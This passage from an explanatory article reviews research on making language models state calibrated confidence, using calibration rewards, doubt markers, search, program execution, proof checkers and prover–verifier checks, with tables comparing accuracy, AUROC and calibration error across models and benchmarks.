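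The reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a one in ten chance of being right still earns slightly more than nothing, provided the model labels it as a guess. Someone else has to decide what level of confidence is too low for an answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They kept both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. They also tested the models on six other question sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

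| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

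On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from the model learning to notice a missing paragraph, which is easier than noticing a gap in its own knowledge. On the other datasets, the average calibration error was still 21 points, though the ranking of answers by confidence remained good.

Training on mathematics gave weaker results. The calibration reward cut the error on other subjects from 0.49 to 0.25, but its AUROC on those subjects was only 0.60. A version first trained on 500 written examples of how to assess uncertainty reached 0.66, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

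Some information about whether the model's answers were correct was available before the calibration reward was added. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, but the probability of its answer tokens did so with an AUROC of 0.72. Prompting this model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 0.09, even when told to skip that analysis, so the improvement came mainly from feedback on the confidence it stated. That model could still give high confidence to contradictory answers in different attempts, particularly on unfamiliar datasets.

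### Training models to flag doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence, *q*, using a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is equivalent to scoring a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then subtracting the squared difference between that score and *q*. Calibration error on their factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

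A model that was right 36% of the time could avoid confident errors by stating 36% confidence in every answer, which would give it a Brier score of about 0.23. The trained model scored better, at 0.166, so it had also learned to separate its better answers from its worse ones. Training mostly sharpened an existing internal pattern related to confidence, which fits the idea that training taught the model to report what it had already computed.

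Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker whenever a step in its reasoning seemed doubtful. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong one lost 2 points without it and scored zero with it. Leaving out the marker is therefore worthwhile when

5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 3.5*p*

which means that the chance of a correct answer has to be above about 57%. A marker in the middle of the reasoning has an advantage over a final percentage, because a system can look something up before the model commits itself.

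Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that included the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Average accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may be unrelated to uncertainty. The untrained model finished with a proper answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did. If all unfinished responses were counted as wrong, both models were right in roughly 30% of the responses they finished.

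*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence before reasoning and again afterwards. The first estimate is how likely the model is to solve the question, so it is trained against the results of a group of attempts. The second is how likely this particular answer is to be right. Comparing the two shows how reasoning changed the model's estimate.

### Search, programs and proofs

A model with a search engine can find a birthday it never learned, just as the source's definitions supplied meanings that the models in an earlier section couldn't work out. Search helps only if the system uses it and finds the right passage. A system that searches only when the model's confidence is low won't search when the model is confident but wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Search also may not fix a miscount of the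 letters in a word.

The source can also be wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that plausible presentation swayed models' judgement of a source even when no other source agreed. Misleading numbers swayed them about as much as a plausible method did. Reasoning didn't correct this. The effect of good presentation was larger with reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and only slightly smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5.

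Running a program gives an exact result where a model's learned rules fail. A one-line program can add 147 and 255 or count the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly, even when the model gave a different answer with high confidence. Tests of model-written code catch errors only in the cases they cover.

A proof checker is stricter. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it rejects persuasive but invalid arguments. However, it can't tell whether the formal statement matches the question the user meant to ask. Other programs have the same limit. If a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a calculator can confirm that the walk takes less than a minute, but it can't detect that the user needs to bring the car.

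### When a second model checks the answer

No program can check most factual claims or advice, so developers often use a second language model as a *verifier*. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = 0.02 / (0.72 + 0.02) = 2.7%

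If the verifier shared the misconceptions behind half of the errors and accepted all of those errors, it would accept 55% of the wrong answers, and 13% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Such overlap is a real danger for redefined words, where DeepSeek repeated most of GPT-6-astra's errors.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a more demanding check. One model, the *prover*, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. A verifier can accept the argument, reject it, or question its weakest claim. If the verifier questions a claim, the prover has to defend it and may change its answer. The system trusts an answer only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

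The researchers used 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and a set from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields.

| Prover and verifier | Coverage (share trusted) | Accuracy, trusted answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
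| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro (up to six attempts) | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, trusted answers were more accurate than the rest for every pair. But high accuracy among trusted answers doesn't prove that the verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite left 43% of Gemini's answers unapproved, even though more than nine in ten of those were right.

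A verifier can catch an error of logic without knowing the subject, for instance by asking how one step follows from another. Sedoc and colleagues think this is why GPT-5.4-mini did so well as a verifier in chemistry, where a wrong sign can ruin a long derivation. Every chemistry answer it accepted was right, although it accepted only about 15 out of 93. But when the prover reasons correctly from a false premise, the verifier has to know that the premise is false.

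When Sonnet gave the same answer in eight separate attempts, which happened on 72% of the GPQA questions, it was right 91.5% of the time. That is better than Haiku did as a verifier in either version, although repeated sampling took eight attempts, more than the three to six calls that verification needed.

The two methods caught different errors. Sonnet gave consistent but wrong answers to 12 questions. Eight of those answers failed the stricter Haiku check, but so did 27 consistent answers that were right. The answers that passed both tests covered 54% of the questions and were 96.3% accurate, which left about four errors.

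On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the ones it didn't accept. The researchers suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Even with the strongest pair, 41% of the trusted answers were wrong.

Sedoc and colleagues could see the collapse on this test only by comparing the accuracy of trusted and untrusted answers, which takes an answer key, even though they describe the collapse as a warning that requires no correct answers. A developer who moved the Sonnet and Haiku pair from GPQA to harder questions would see coverage drop from 77% to 31%, which looks like suitable caution. The developer would have to grade some answers to discover that the verifier was approving the wrong ones.
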